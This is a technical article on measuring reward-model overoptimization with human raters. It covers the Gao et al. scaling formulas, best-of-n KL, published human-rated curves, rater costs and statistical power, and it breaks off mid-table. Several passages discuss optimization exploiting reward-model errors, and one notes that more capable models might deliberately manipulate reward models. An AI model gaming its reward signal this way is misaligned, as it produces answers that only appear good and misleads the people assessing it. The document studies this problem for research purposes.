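# Measuring reward-model overoptimization with human raters: cost and statistical power

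## What is an overoptimization curve, and why was it measured without humans?

Reward-model overoptimization is a decline in a language model's real quality caused by optimizing it too hard against a learned estimate of quality. Because people can't grade every answer a model writes during training, developers collect a limited number of human comparisons, train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and use its scores as the training signal. The answers improve at first, but past some point they get worse by human judgment while the scores keep rising. The overoptimization curve plots true quality against the amount of optimization, so it rises to a peak and then falls. This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

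Anyone who trains a model this way wants to know where the peak is and how high it is. The standard formulas come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI (2022). They fitted the formulas to scores from a large reward model instead of human ratings of the optimized models. The same formulas may or may not describe human judgment, and testing whether they do is hard largely because of the sample size it requires.

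### Reward models, and two ways to optimize against them

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual way to train a reward model, using summaries of Reddit posts. Raters read a post and two summaries and pick the better summary. The reward model gives each summary a score based on the post, and training adjusts the model until the difference between two summaries' scores matches the log odds that a rater picks the first. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance that the rater picks the first, and a difference of 1 means a 73% chance. The model's score is the proxy reward. The gold reward is whatever a study treats as the true measure of quality, ideally people's own judgments.

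A developer can increase the proxy reward in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the weights stay fixed. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means harder optimization. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends best-of-n for experiments because it performs reliably and is easy to analyse.

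The horizontal axis of an overoptimization curve measures how much optimization has taken place. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which expresses in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. For example, suppose the optimized model samples answers from the starting model and returns the first one that falls in a chosen subset. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the subset's probability, so if one answer in ten falls in the subset, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues write their formulas in terms of its square root, the distance d.

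For best-of-n there is no need to estimate the KL divergence from samples, because it follows from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose we rank the starting model's possible answers by proxy reward and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. For a random answer, u is uniform. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence from the starting model is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n answers. Since log u averages −1/n for those answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.2 nats for best-of-8, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

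Researchers long treated this formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can move this model at most log 2, about 0.69 nats, from its original distribution, yet the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above assumes that percentiles are continuous, which fails when individual answers have non-negligible probability. The formula is close as long as n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is guaranteed when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1.

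### What Gao and colleagues did

The experiments used the setting of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, with prompts from a broad range of language tasks. The gold reward came from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. A model that stands in for human raters in this way is called a synthetic gold. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averages zero, and each gold score therefore measures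 the gain over that model.

Even here, the smooth hump appears only in the average over many prompts. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy score of the selected answer rose steadily from −0.19 to 0.95 as n went from 1 to 30,000. The gold score rose from −0.52 to 0.48 at n = 10, where the answer was a sponge, fell to −0.34 at n = 100, where it was a tornado, and then rose again to 0.55.

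Two formulas fitted the mean gold reward R:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Each pair of coefficients α and β belongs to one proxy model and one method. The researchers proposed the best-of-n form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The new results matched the formula. This was a true advance prediction, which most fitted curves in machine learning lack, but the sixtyfold increase in n extended the data by only 30% in units of d, from 2.4 to 3.2. At n = 60,000, the guarantee from Beirami and colleagues would hold only if every single answer were far rarer than one in 3.6 billion, so the true distance may be somewhat smaller for prompts with short answers. For reinforcement learning, the researchers also fitted the early part of each curve and extrapolated, but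 they do not count that as an advance prediction.

### Where each formula peaks and where it returns to zero

For best-of-n the slope of R is α − 2βd. It vanishes at d* = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero when α = βd, at d = α/β, which is exactly twice the peak distance. (The paper's caption for its plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/2β, but that is the peak's location and not its height.)

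For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at βd*. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.72 times the peak distance.

Both curves become simpler if one measures distance as a fraction of the distance at the peak, x = d/d*, and reward as a fraction of the peak gain H. The best-of-n form becomes x(2 − x), a symmetric parabola. The reinforcement-learning form becomes x(1 − log x), which rises more steeply and declines more slowly. Neither form has any other free parameters, so the position and height of the peak determine the whole curve.

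The gain falls to zero further out than a plot against d suggests, because KL divergence grows with the square of d. A best-of-n model loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and a model trained by reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. If the best-of-n gain peaked at n = 8, it would vanish near n = 335. If it peaked at n = 64, it would vanish at roughly n = 890,000, which is too large to test in practice.

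Gao and colleagues attribute a shortfall in α to noise in what the proxy rewards, since selecting on noise wastes some of the optimization without doing harm. They attribute the fall itself, which β governs, mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Consistent with this interpretation, β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, which moves the peak outward and upward. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit all proxy sizes. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

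Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so distances on the two curves can't be compared directly. The logarithmic form also has an infinite slope at d = 0, which the researchers acknowledge is probably wrong near the origin. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixed the slope but extrapolated substantially worse.

### Why a model stood in for the raters

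Stiennon and colleagues had already found that human preference rises and then falls as optimization continues, but the shape of that curve was hard to measure with human labels. Gao and colleagues explain that estimating a preference probability accurately takes many labels, that small effects increase the number needed, and that fitting a scaling law requires many such estimates, each with its own labels. A synthetic gold reward model scores an output in a fraction of a second and always gives it the same score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that people cannot supply scores quickly enough to follow a training run as it happens, and notes that nearly all earlier work had relied on synthetic settings.

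Because a gold reward model replaces human raters, the experiment measures the gap between two models. Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to real settings, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. In their experiment, the gold and proxy models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. If the proxies make some of the same mistakes as the gold model, the gold model's scores won't reveal them, and the real decline could start earlier or be steeper than the synthetic one.

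They think the main limitation is a different omission, the gap between labels and what people want. Raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to do the job, and optimization can exploit that gap as well, but a synthetic gold model doesn't reproduce it. The riddle is an example of the problem. The gold model scored the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and a rambling answer about potholes at 0.55, so the curve would have counted a switch to the worse answer as an improvement. The researchers also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

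Later work has mostly changed what stands in for human raters. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and again found that quality rose and then fell as d increased, for three training objectives and three model sizes. The form d(α − β log d) fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data did not distinguish the two forms even with an automated judge.

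*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives theoretical limits on the curve. It models answer quality as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and proves that the gain over the starting model can never exceed σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. Since d = √K, the gain can grow at most in proportion to d. This agrees with the early part of the best-of-n form and rules out the infinite initial slope of the other form. A second limit on the gain grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and optimizing beyond that limit adds no gain. The theory explains why the gain rises and levels off, but does not by itself explain why it falls. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the paper leaves a test with human preferences to future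 work.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) replaced human raters with a "gold" model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. It agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. By the gold model's scores, reward models that give a bare verdict usually trained better story-writers than reward models that reason first, although the reasoning models were more accurate on a fixed test set. Raychev and colleagues stress that these scores are not human judgments of the generated stories. They also had a different model judge 80 pairs of stories comparing the two kinds of training. Writers trained with bare-verdict reward models won 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%), and Raychev and colleagues call this check inconclusive.

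### The curve in win rates

A study with human raters has to work with intervals like that one. In each judgment, a rater chooses between two answers to one prompt instead of assigning a gold score. A model's win rate is the share of judgments in which raters prefer its answers. A win rate of 50% against the starting model means no gain, and the margin is the excess over 50%.

A worked curve gives the later arithmetic something to hold on to. Let the optimized model's win rate against the starting model climb from 50% to 65% at the peak, so that the peak gain H is 15 points. The figure is an assumption, and not an extravagant one: by the result of Beirami and colleagues that best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons, a proxy that ranked answers exactly as the raters do could approach 67% with only two draws. Treat the win rate as linear in gold reward. The true link is usually an S-shaped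 curve, but it is nearly straight in this range: a model with half the peak's reward would win 57.7% of judgments on the S-curve and 57.5% on the line. The two formulas then give these win rates:

| Distance, in units of d* | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n form | Reinforcement-learning form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 61.3% | 62.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 65% |
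| 1.5 | 2.25 | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 59.2% |

A study estimates these percentages from a sample of judgments, and the standard error is the typical distance between the sample's win rate and the one that unlimited judgments would give. For N independent judgments and a true win rate p, it equals √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 50/√N percentage points when p is near 50%. A hundred judgments give a standard error of 5 points, and the 80 in the story audit give 5.6. At the 65% peak, the exact figure for a hundred judgments is 4.8 points, so using the 50% value throughout slightly overstates the error.

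Power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. The usual test counts a difference as detected when the observed margin is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. With 80 judgments, the worked curve's 15-point peak would pass this test about three times in four, but a true 5-point margin would pass only about one time in seven. The common target of 90% power requires a true margin of about 3.24 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to pass the test plus 1.28 so that nine samples in ten pass despite random variation.

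## How many points and judgments have human-rated curves had, and what does a judgment cost?

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published several curves in which people rated a language model at increasing levels of optimization. Most have only a few points, and only one, for summaries of Reddit posts, clearly continues past the peak in human preference. The plots show error bars but no sample sizes, so readers have to estimate the curves' precision from other numbers in the papers.

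### The summarization curves

Stiennon and colleagues plotted two kinds of curve. For the first, they trained summarizers with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, against an early version of their reward model. They varied the KL penalty, which lowers the training reward as the model moves away from its starting point, so a smaller penalty let the model move further. Raters then compared each model's summaries with reference summaries written by the posters themselves. Past the peak, preference fell until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. The paper describes "a range of policies" (trained models) without giving the number. One, mentioned in the caption, had a KL of 250 nats, a distance d of about 16.

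The second plot uses best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, or about 6.6 nats. The researchers picked the best summary with each of three reward models and with ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts words shared with the reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models.

The error bars in both plots span one standard error either way, so a bar should cover the true win rate only about two times in three. Neither the captions nor the discussion gives the number of judgments per point, but readers can estimate it from the error bars. For example, a standard error of 2 percentage points implies about 625 judgments.

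The paper does count the judgments it used to train reward models, broken down by which two models the raters were comparing. Nine of the models in that list belong to one optimization path. They are a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and eight versions of it that the researchers optimized against the same early reward model as in the falling PPO curve. These counts are for comparisons with the reference summaries:

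| Model | KL from the start (nats) | Judgments | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0 | 1,335 | 1.4 |
| Best-of-8 | 1.2 | 393 | 2.5 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 | 52 | 6.9 |
| Best-of-128 | 3.9 | 602 | 2.0 |
| Best-of-256 | 4.5 | 307 | 2.9 |
| Best-of-512 | 5.2 | 52 | 6.9 |
| PPO, penalty 0.10 | 3.8 | 981 | 1.6 |
| PPO, penalty 0.07 | 9.4 | 215 | 3.4 |
| PPO, penalty 0.05 | 19.0 | 208 | 3.5 |

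The table counts training labels, and the plotted points may also rest on other judgments, so it is only a guide to the scale of the effort. The counts are uneven because the researchers had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. With 52 judgments, the standard error is nearly half of the worked curve's 15-point peak gain.

The gain over the starting model is even less certain. Both models' win rates are measured against the reference summaries, so the error in the gain combines the errors in both win rates. That error is about 2.1 points for the first PPO model (√(1.6² + 1.4²)) and about 7.1 points for best-of-512.

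Raters made 4,256 judgments between pairs of summaries from the second PPO model and 4,037 between pairs from the third, about twenty times as many as they made between those two models and the references. Such pairs help a reward model learn finer distinctions, but they can't locate a curve because a model compared with itself wins half the time by construction.

The list also includes direct comparisons of best-of-n and PPO: 752 judgments between best-of-8 and the first PPO model, 218 between best-of-64 and the second, and 216 between best-of-512 and the third. Stiennon and colleagues say, without showing the data, that raters found the two methods similar in quality at equal average reward, although PPO had moved further from its starting point. That finding may rest on these comparisons, but the two smaller ones each have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points and could easily miss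 a 5-point difference.

### Web answers and chat assistants

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They plotted how often raters preferred best-of-n answers from the 175-billion-parameter model to its unselected answers, for n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. Best-of-1 is the unselected model itself, so the curve has three informative points, at about 0.6, 1.8 and 3.2 nats. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time, 18 points above an even split. This is close to the 15 points assumed for the worked curve, though the WebGPT curve may not have peaked yet.

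After reinforcement learning, the same model won only 58% of comparisons with the starting model. Nakano and colleagues stopped training at about 12 nats. They had used human raters to compare "a couple of different KL budgets" and choose the stopping point, but they published the preference rate for only one. One point isn't enough to tell whether quality was still rising at 12 nats or had already begun to fall. They suspected that reinforcement learning overoptimized the reward model more easily than best-of-n did.

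For most of their scaling experiments, they replaced the raters with a second reward model trained on separate data, because human evaluations were "noisy and expensive". This model predicted human preference well up to n = 64, but they expected it to overestimate preference at large enough n. They collected 21,548 comparisons in total, but many evaluation judgments were reused as training data, so the number of judgments per point can't be worked out from that total.

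In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers talk to two saved versions of a chat assistant at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They converted the win counts to Elo scores, the scale used for chess players, on which a 65% win rate is a lead of about 108 points. They published scores at several stages of four training runs of a 52-billion-parameter model, and for best-of-n with n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, where scores kept rising with n. They put best-of-64 at 4.2 nats by using log n alone, but the full formula gives 3.2. Their points therefore need converting before they go on a common axis.

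In the two training runs that used all the available data, the assistants improved considerably, but their Elo scores fell well short of the reward model's predictions. Part of the shortfall came from a difference in the conversations being scored, not from overoptimization. The predictions were based on single replies added to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowd workers judged conversations that the two competing models wrote as they went. When Bai and colleagues ran the reward model on the crowd workers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. A study that measures proxy reward and human preference on different prompts can therefore mistake a change of prompts for a decline in quality.

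Bai and colleagues also called tests of this kind "slow and expensive" and relied on a cheaper check for much of their analysis. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized against one and scored the results with the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates overoptimization with the same kind of split. Bai and colleagues note that both reward models may fail in the same way, which is also a weakness of a synthetic gold model.

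Other studies provide fewer points and judgments to count. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulated raters with commercial language models and added random label noise to imitate human inconsistency. It reports that the simulation captures important features of human annotation, including overoptimization, but this match is qualitative and gives little evidence about which formula fits. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), which aligned models in one language with a reward model from another, plotted win rates against KL divergence and found no clear relation. Its points come from different aligned models, not successive stages of one, so the plot can't rule out a peak in win rate as a single model is optimized further. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) plotted a reward model's own validation scores against KL divergence and used a language model to judge pairs of answers.

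The table below collects the human-rated points. "Not given" means that the plot and its discussion state no count.

| Curve | Rated points beyond the start | Judgments per point | Raters | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO plot | several | not given | contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | up to 250 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO training labels | 3 | 208 to 981 | same | 3.8 to 19.0 |
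| Stiennon and colleagues, best-of-n plot | several for each of four metrics | not given | same | up to 6.6 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, best-of-n training labels | 5 | 52 to 602 | same | 1.2 to 5.2 |
| Nakano and colleagues, best-of-n | 3 | not given | up to 56 contractors | 0.6 to 3.2 |
| Nakano and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 1 | not given | same | about 12 |
| Bai and colleagues, best-of-n | 3 | not given | crowd workers from MTurk and Upwork | 0.6 to 3.2 |
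| Bai and colleagues, reinforcement learning | several in each of four runs | not given | same | typically below 100 |

These studies also calculate win rates slightly differently. Bai and colleagues discarded a comparison when the worker was unsure which reply was better, while Nakano and colleagues counted ties as half a win in their main evaluations. Suppose raters can't decide in a fifth of cases and split 65 to 35 in the rest. The win rate is 65% if ties are discarded and 62% if they count as half. A curve that mixes the two conventions could therefore show a 3-point drop caused only by the change in how ties are handled.

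### From minutes to dollars

The cost of a judgment depends mainly on how long it takes and the rater's hourly pay. Stiennon et al. and Nakano et al. both paid by the hour, so slower tasks cost proportionally more.

A comparison in the WebGPT project took about ten minutes on average. Raters read two answers with their references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and could mark how well the references supported each claim. Most of these steps were optional in 90% of comparisons. The researchers trained on only the final verdict, so much of the time went into helping raters reach it carefully.

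Summaries are quicker to judge. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons and say that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, each comparison took between two and nine minutes. That time includes writing down what the rater understood from each summary before seeing the post. Three minutes per comparison is a reasonable estimate for a short, simple task, and ten minutes for a long one.

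Raters also need training. In the WebGPT project, candidates went through a paid trial of a few hours, and all labelers judged about 100 shared comparisons that the researchers had already judged. The average contractor produced about 385 comparisons, or 64 hours of work. The shared set took about 17 hours, and a three-hour trial brings the total to 20, which adds roughly 30% to the cost of the rating itself. (This assumes that all 56 contractors rated comparisons and that the shared ones came on top of the total.)

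The overhead depends on how much work each rater does. If each had made only 100 judgments, training them would have more than doubled the price of a judgment. Using fewer raters is cheaper, but then a few people's tastes dominate the result. For example, five contractors supplied about half of the WebGPT data.

Researcher time is harder to estimate. Stiennon and colleagues wrote instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. The estimate here includes 40 hours per study, plus the time to judge 100 shared comparisons, at an assumed $100 an hour. It spreads this cost over 5,000 judgments and assumes that one in ten is too uncertain to use.

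The hourly wages are assumptions too: $20 for a general rater on a short task and $100 for a specialist, such as a lawyer or physician, on a long one.

| | General rater, short task | Specialist, long task |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per judgment | 3 | 10 |
| Assumed hourly pay | $20 | $100 |
| Rating time | $1.00 | $16.67 |
| Trial and shared comparisons (30%) | $0.30 | $5.00 |
| Researcher time | $0.90 | $1.13 |
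| Loss of one judgment in ten | $0.24 | $2.53 |
| Price per usable judgment | $2.44 | $25.33 |

Rounded, a judgment costs $2.50 at the low end and $25 at the high end. Everything except researcher time scales with the assumed wage, so anyone with a real quote can substitute it. The low price holds only for a study of several thousand judgments. At 1,000 judgments, the same researcher time is spread over fewer judgments, which raises the low price to about $6.40 and the high price to about $30.

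Collecting judgments in live chats can cost more. In the chats run by Bai and colleagues, best-of-n models were slower because workers had to wait for the finished reply, so the researchers raised pay to compensate. Waiting time tends to grow with n, so the most optimized points are the most expensive to rate. Generating all the answers in advance avoids this but rules out open-ended conversation. Each reinforcement-learning point also needs its own training run, whereas best-of-n needs only extra samples. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer.

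At these prices, the 4,145 judgments in the summarization path above would cost about $10,000 with general raters and $104,000 with specialists. For a single point on the curve, a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 judgments, which cost $250 with general raters and $2,500 with specialists. A standard error of 1 percentage point takes 2,500 judgments, which cost $6,250 with general raters and $62,500 with specialists.

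## How many judgments does one point on the curve need?

The number of judgments needed depends mostly on the size of the difference to be detected. When the win rate is near 50%, a single judgment has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the win rate from n independent judgments has a standard error of about 0.5/√n.

For 90% power, the true margin has to be 3.24 standard errors. Setting the margin equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives

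n ≈ 2.63/margin²

Here the margin is a fraction, so 5 points is 0.05. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments.

| True win rate | Margin | Judgments needed | Standard error at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 15 points | 117 | 4.6 points |
| 60% | 10 points | 263 | 3.1 points |
| 55% | 5 points | about 1,050 | 1.5 points |
| 53% | 3 points | about 2,900 | 0.9 points |
| 51% | 1 point | about 26,300 | 0.3 points |

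At $2.50 to $25 per judgment, the last row would cost between $66,000 and $660,000. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favor their own answers when they act as judges, includes an independent power analysis that gives about 114 observations for the same win rate, test and power as the first row, close to the number there. The rule gives slightly more because it uses the variance at a 50% win rate, and the variance at 65% is 9% smaller.

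Detecting a gain takes far fewer judgments than measuring its size. With 117 judgments, the 95% interval around an observed 65% runs from about 56% to 74%, which shows that the model improved but gives only a rough estimate of how high the peak is.

### How large are real margins?

Researchers have usually collected far fewer judgments than the lower rows require. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. Raters scored 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common design had three ratings per item. These studies used rating scales, so the rule above doesn't apply directly. But simulations with realistic variation between items and raters showed that 100 items and three raters usually give less than 80% power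 unless the difference being tested is at least a fifth of the scale.

Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect. Card and colleagues illustrate this with a system that 65% of people prefer, the same share as at the peak of the worked curve. With 100 people, more than 80% of studies detect the preference, but with 25 people only about 30% do. In a study of 25 people, at least 18 (72%) have to choose the better system for the result to pass the usual significance test, so every study of that size that detects the preference also overestimates it.

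Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* that recent human evaluations of summaries still typically used only 50 to 100 examples. For systems of nearly equal quality, they estimated a power of about 0.2 with 100 examples and 0.5 with 500. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) studied 4,004 comparisons between translation systems at Microsoft. Each comparison had about 600 ratings per system, but most of the differences were still too small to detect reliably. Wei and colleagues estimated that planned interim tests, which stop collecting ratings once a difference is clear, would save 18% of the ratings at the same power. That helps, but halving the margin still quadruples the number of ratings needed.

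Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied the same 2.63 rule to two public collections of human votes. On Chatbot Arena, users type any prompt they like and vote between two models' answers. MT-Bench uses a fixed set of questions with structured tasks. Lee kept the 34 Arena pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench. The judgments needed for 90% power are in parentheses:

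| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 32.1 points (26) | 28.5 points (32) |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 points (73) | 18.7 points (75) |
| 10th percentile | 8.2 points (395) | 4.7 points (1,175) |
| Pairs within 10 points | 6 of 34 | 3 of 15 |
| Median margin of those pairs | 7.2 points (506) | 3.7 points (1,878) |

Lee overstates the Arena result by saying that 17.6% of pairs need 500 or more judgments. The 17.6% are the six of 34 pairs within 10 points, and a 10-point margin needs only 263 judgments. The median margin among the six needs 506, so about three of the 34 pairs, or 9%, need 500 or more. The MT-Bench figures come from only three pairs, and Lee's 95% interval for the 10th-percentile margin there runs from 0.7 to 23 points.

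Points on an overoptimization curve are likely to be harder to tell apart than most Arena pairs, because they are versions of one model rather than different models with clearly different abilities. Three quarters of the Arena margins are larger than the worked curve's entire peak gain of 15 points, and neighboring points on the curve are even closer together.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin before choosing the sample size. In one example, a pilot of 50 judgments produces a win rate of 56%, for which the rule gives a sample size of 731. But the standard error of that win rate is 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 70%, which needs only 66 judgments, or 50%, a tie that no number of judgments would resolve. A pilot this small can detect a very large margin, but it is too imprecise to set the sample size for a small one.

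### Comparing two models directly or through a baseline

To find out whether quality has fallen, a researcher has to compare how often two models beat the starting model. Suppose the model at the peak wins 65% of its comparisons with the starting model, and a more heavily optimized one wins 60%. On the best-of-n form of the worked curve, the win rate has fallen by these 5 points at about 1.6 times the peak distance.

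If each model gets n judgments against the starting model, each win rate has a variance of 0.25/n, and the difference between them has a variance of 0.5/n. Doubling the variance doubles the judgments needed per model, from about 1,050 to about 2,100, or about 4,200 for both models. If raters instead choose directly between the two models' answers, there is only one win rate to estimate, and about 1,050 judgments are enough.

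The factor of four assumes that a model's margin over 50% in a direct comparison equals the gap between the two win rates, which is true if win rates are linear in reward. It is nearly true on the S-shaped link, where a model that wins 65% against the starting model would win 55.3% against one that wins 60%, a margin of 5.3 points instead of 5. The power calculation in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives 796 observations per condition, or 1,592 in total, to tell 50% from 57% with 80% power. Testing a single win rate of 57% against 50% with the same power takes about 400, a quarter as many.

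The curve has to show both how high quality was and how much it fell, but comparing two models directly measures only the fall. Judgments against the starting model can also be reused in several comparisons. With five models, 2,100 judgments per model add up to 10,500, the same total as comparing all ten pairs directly. With more than five, the shared baseline requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair.

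A study can recover some of the loss by showing raters the same starting-model answer in both comparisons. If that answer is poor, both optimized models benefit, and the error partly cancels in the difference. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the total would fall from 4,200 to about 2,900.

### What deterministic labels hide

Synthetic experiments avoid most of this cost because their judge is perfectly consistent. Gao and colleagues tried drawing the gold model's labels at random and got noisier results. People are less consistent, and in the summarization data of Stiennon and colleagues, two labelers who saw the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time.

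A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose that one answer in each pair is really better, and that each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = (1 − e)² + e², which gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

Rater errors pull the measured win rate towards 50%. If a model's answer is really better in a share p of the pairs, raters prefer it in a share p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The observed margin is therefore the true margin multiplied by 1 − 2e. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, so the errors multiply it by 1/(1 − 2e)², or 1/(2A − 1).

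At 72% agreement, e is about 17% and the factor is 1/0.44, or about 2.3. A true 5-point margin shrinks to 3.3 points, and the number of judgments needed rises from about 1,050 to 2,400. Stiennon and colleagues report that the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, and the best labelers on 85% of the easiest. If two raters agreed at those rates, the factors would be 3.3 and 1.4.

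The same data provide a rough check on the model. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The model, which assumes independent errors at the 17% rate, predicts 78%.

The correction applies only to margins that come from a source without rater errors, such as a deterministic gold model. If such a model put the peak win rate at 72.6%, raters who agree with each other 72% of the time would report 65%. A researcher who planned from the gold model's figure would collect about 50 judgments when the study needs 117.

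Applying the correction to a margin that human raters produced would count their errors twice. The worked curve's 65% is a share of human judgments, so 117 is already the right number. The same goes for synthetic scores converted to win rates with the S-shaped link, which already allows for raters sometimes choosing the lower-scoring answer. The correction also fails when raters disagree because they want different things. There is then no error to remove, and the share of people who prefer each answer is the quantity of interest. Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of the noise to comparisons that are "quite difficult and subjective", which suggests a mixture of mistakes and differences in taste.

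### Ties

The rule gives the number of decisive judgments, so a study that allows ties has to collect more. Among the Arena pairs, Lee found a median tie rate of 11%, and 21% among pairs within 10 points of each other. Ties are most common among these close pairs, which already need the largest samples. At a tie rate of 21%, getting 1,050 decisive judgments takes about 1,330 judgments in total.

Counting each tie as half a win leaves this number at 1,330, because it shrinks both the margin and the variance by the tie rate. Lee reports that half-wins raise the requirement by about 60%, but that calculation puts the smaller margin into the 2.63 rule without also reducing the variance. The correct increase is about 27%, the same as for discarding ties.

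### Several judgments from one prompt or one rater

The rule also assumes that judgments are independent. If several judgments share a prompt, a researcher can multiply the sample size by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. For raters who see the same two answers, and a win rate near 50%, ρ equals 2A − 1, the quantity that measured rater error above. At 72% agreement it is 0.44.

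If three raters judge every pair of answers, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.44 = 1.88, so three judgments on one prompt give as much information as 1.6 judgments on separate prompts. Detecting a 5-point margin then takes about 1,980 judgments on 660 prompts instead of 1,050 judgments on 1,050 prompts. Majority votes make each verdict more reliable, but the same number of judgments gives a more precise win rate if each is on a new prompt. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, though their reason was to gather as many labels as possible.

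Raters can cause a larger problem because each one contributes many judgments. Suppose that raters have slightly different tastes, so that the win rate each would report, given unlimited judgments, varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between two judgments by the same rater is then only 0.01. For a 5-point margin, the number of judgments needed depends on how many raters share the work equally:

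| Raters | Judgments needed in total | Judgments per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,160 | 12 |
| 40 | about 1,410 | 35 |
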